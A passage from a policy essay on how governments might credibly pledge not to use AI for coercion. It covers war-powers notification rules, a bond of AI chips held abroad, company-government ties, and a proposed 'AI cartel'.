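The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours and normally to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the time limit did not apply to its air campaign in Libya because the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". A law that required consultation before any attack would give opponents a chance to object before it began.

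The wording would need care. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an AI-run cyber-attack could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Separate rules apply to covert action, which the government intends never to acknowledge. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress, and can sometimes delay even that as long as the intelligence committees are told "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline.

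Even a strict law would miss much coercion. A president can make a threat without anyone's permission, and if the threat succeeds, there is no attack for Congress to debate. Cutting off AI services would not count as war. Congress might also favor coercion more than the president does.

#### A bond

Patell and Guest suggest that the refundable deposit described earlier could be AI chips held in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. American companies would use the chips remotely, so the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely without losing their benefit. A cash deposit with a repayment date is weaker, because a patient government could wait for repayment and then break its promise. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that positive incentives work best when the benefits continue for as long as the conduct is good,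 a condition the chips would meet.

In the earlier example, a hostile leader gained 10 and lost 6 by breaking the promise, so a bond worth 5 would be enough to deter it. A decisive lead changed those figures to 100 and 3, so the bond would have to be worth more than 97. Patell and Guest worry about this second situation, in which the leader might also take the chips back by force. A bond looks more promising against ordinary coercion, because few governments would risk a large share of their computing power to win a trade dispute.

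Somebody would still have to decide whether the promise had been broken. The host country would have a reason to make false accusations if it could keep the chips, and the leader could coerce the host. Patell and Guest mention the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent for automatic penalties. Under it, any participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But it relied on states agreeing to penalise a much weaker country. It also let a participant complain on its own judgement, which a leading AI state would be unlikely to accept with its own chips at stake.

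Chips with hardware that blocks certain AI systems from running could in principle make the pledge harder to break, but the technology may need several more years of development.

### Who can promise when companies build the systems?

A government can pledge not to coerce anyone while a company in its territory holds the means to do so. Clause 6 of the draft therefore makes the government responsible for both its requests to the company and the company's own decisions. Without this clause, a leader could privately ask a company to suspend another country's AI services and then call the suspension a commercial matter.

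Companies' own promises cannot substitute for a government pledge, because governments can overrule companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and American law lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders. A company may also want government business. Patell and Guest cite military contracts for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. A government could obtain strategic capabilities without owning any of these companies.

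Rivals may ignore the distinction between companies and governments. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. If a London-based company's game-playing program was enough to alarm them, a pledge that bound only American officials would leave out much of what China fears.

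Private ownership can also make a promise more believable. If both the government and its suppliers have publicly refused to take part in coercion, more people would have to cooperate to break the promise secretly, and some of them may resign or talk to journalists. Competition between companies also makes secrecy harder. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption, so neither could have kept the problem secret alone, and a government that wanted to do so would have had to silence both. This protection would disappear if one company moved far ahead or if the government took over the leading laboratories.

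Vaynman and Volpe think private companies may matter as much as states. They want both in what they call an AI cartel, a small group that would set common standards for military AI. They expect companies to join to keep access to valuable markets and government support. A cartel could enforce the separation of military and civilian systems more easily than a treaty with 190 members. But its members would apply stricter rules to outsiders than to themselves, and most of the countries with reason to fear coercion would be outsiders, so those countries would also need promises from the cartel's members.
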